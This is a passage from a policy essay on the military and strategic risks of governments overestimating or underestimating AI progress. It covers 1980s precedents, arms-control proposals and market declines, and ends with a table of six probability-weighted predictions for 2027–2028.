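These successes are uneven. Pruet and colleagues, whose company sells deep learning, conclude from the past decade that it will solve any problem on which people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. The claim is bold, but it fits code and mathematics well, where a computer can, for example, check a proof completely. It fits war badly because a commander may not learn for years whether a plan was good, and cannot fight the same battle again with a different one.

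In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that people can easily check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organizations to set the pace at which it transforms society. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless someone speeds those up too. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

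They are probably right about the Pentagon, which has to test systems, train people and rewrite its procedures. The Remote Labor Index is some evidence against the chasm, because scores have risen sixteenfold on open-ended projects judged by people. Their argument also applies less to attackers. A criminal breaking into a hospital's computers doesn't need a budget hearing or a training program, so slow institutions may delay defense more than attack.

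Investors became less confident in the same months that the machines improved. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). A chip stock index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters (November 2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

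A fall in prices could turn into a new kind of AI winter, in which investors rather than a government withdraw the money. This would not show that the technology had failed. DARPA's computing budget fell in 1986 mainly because of the federal deficit, and the best Remote Labor Index score more than doubled between July and November. Lower prices could still slow progress by making the next data center harder to finance.

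The 1980s are therefore a much better guide to how governments will behave than to how AI will develop. They give good reason to expect that governments will exaggerate their rivals' capabilities, that oversight will come late and that controls will leak, but little reason to expect that AI will stall as expert systems did.

### If officials believe too much

If the Pentagon overestimates AI, it can let most of its contracts lapse, but it will have more trouble recovering if it has already dismissed the analysts who did the work or if units have stopped practicing without AI. Officials can limit the damage by keeping contracts short, testing each system on its intended job, and keeping enough trained people to take over when it fails. Hegseth's rule that the newest models should reach the military within 30 days makes that testing harder.

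A government might attack a rival it wrongly believes is about to gain a decisive weapon, which is a greater danger than the sales companies lose to needless export controls. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever its true state. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI would not let a country safely destroy another's nuclear forces, because the attacker could never test such an attack and the defender could use decoys and hide its weapons. Parnas made much the same argument about missile defense. Even if Fearon is right, a frightened president who disagreed with him might still attack.

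Sarah Kreps thinks a fast, open race to AGI might be safer than a slow one, because the most dangerous period is a long stretch of uncertainty before AGI. Miles Brundage replies that racing already makes companies cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but the cryptography pause suggests that governments become more secretive as AI becomes more useful to them.

### If officials believe too little

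Underestimating AI does the most harm to purchases that have to last for decades. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and survive by being hard to find. Suppose that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast. By 2040 sensors would have advanced by a century's worth of progress at the usual rate, putting them about fifty years ahead of what the Navy would otherwise have expected when the last submarine retires. The tenfold figure is only an assumption, and physics may limit how far away anyone can detect a submarine, but planning for sensors to improve at the usual rate also relies on an assumption.

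An official who expects little of AI may also back only one method. DARPA discounted neural networks in 1983 because it preferred hand-written rules. Chessen and Martell want public money for alternatives to today's language models, partly so that China cannot surprise the United States with a different approach. The Manhattan Project's managers also funded more than one approach, at much greater expense.

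For arms control, the main harm from underestimating AI is lost time. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the RAND collection, think ordinary arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian systems look alike, so inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies make military AI recognizable, for example with special hardware or watermarks, and deny those that refuse access to profitable markets. This would take years to set up, so governments that start only after AI has become dangerous will probably be too late.

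Some measures are worthwhile whether officials overestimate or underestimate AI progress. Repairing old software protects hospitals against human hackers as well as AI ones. Independent testers can expose a bad product or discover an ability that nobody expected. Both measures cost little compared with a submarine, and neither requires officials to predict when AGI will arrive.

### Six predictions

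The probabilities below are the author's own rough judgments.

| Prediction | Precedent | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's AGI committee will not publish its report by January 31, 2027 | DARPA stopped publishing annual reports on Strategic Computing five years before the program ended | 80% | Publication by that date |
| The best Remote Labor Index score will reach 70 percent by December 31, 2027 | Speech recognition and parallel computers met their measurable targets from 1983 | 75% | A best published score below 70 percent |
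| By December 31, 2027, anyone will be able to download a model that matches Claude Mythos 5.2 in cybersecurity | Ordinary workstations passed the supercomputer limits of the 1990s | 80% | Independent tests that find no such model |
| The Pentagon will not publish a comparison of people doing the same work with and without GenAI.mil by December 31, 2027 | Officials said a logistics program had repaid decades of AI research, apparently without publishing a calculation | 80% | Publication of such a comparison |
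| No Chinese model will rank first on the testing company Artificial Analysis's main index before January 1, 2028 | American officials repeatedly overestimated rivals | 80% | A Chinese model in first place, even briefly |
| The Commerce Department will raise or drop its limit of 21,000 on chips for China by December 31, 2028 | The supercomputer threshold doubled about every 13 months from 1991 to 2002 | 60% | A limit still at 21,000 or lower |

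The prediction about the Remote Labor Index assumes a slowdown. Because scores move slowly near 0 and 100 percent, progress is easier to compare using the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds rose 27-fold, from about 0.026 in October 2025 to 0.70 in November 2026. Another 27-fold rise would bring the score to 95 percent. If the odds grow only about fivefold, which is half that progress on a logarithmic scale, the score will be about 79 percent. The remaining projects are probably the hardest, and the July result depended partly on a larger budget, so 70 percent is a more cautious target.

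The evidence for the prediction about Chinese models is weaker than its probability may suggest. One good model could close a three-month gap, whereas the earlier rivals were much further behind. The main reason for confidence is that American companies have more chips and hold back their best models for a time, so they can respond quickly to a Chinese release.

The chip limit is the least certain of the six. Unlike computer buyers in the 1990s, China has no easy substitute for the restricted machines. The department may raise the limit anyway to increase sales, as it did for the H200, but Congress could stop it by writing a limit into law.
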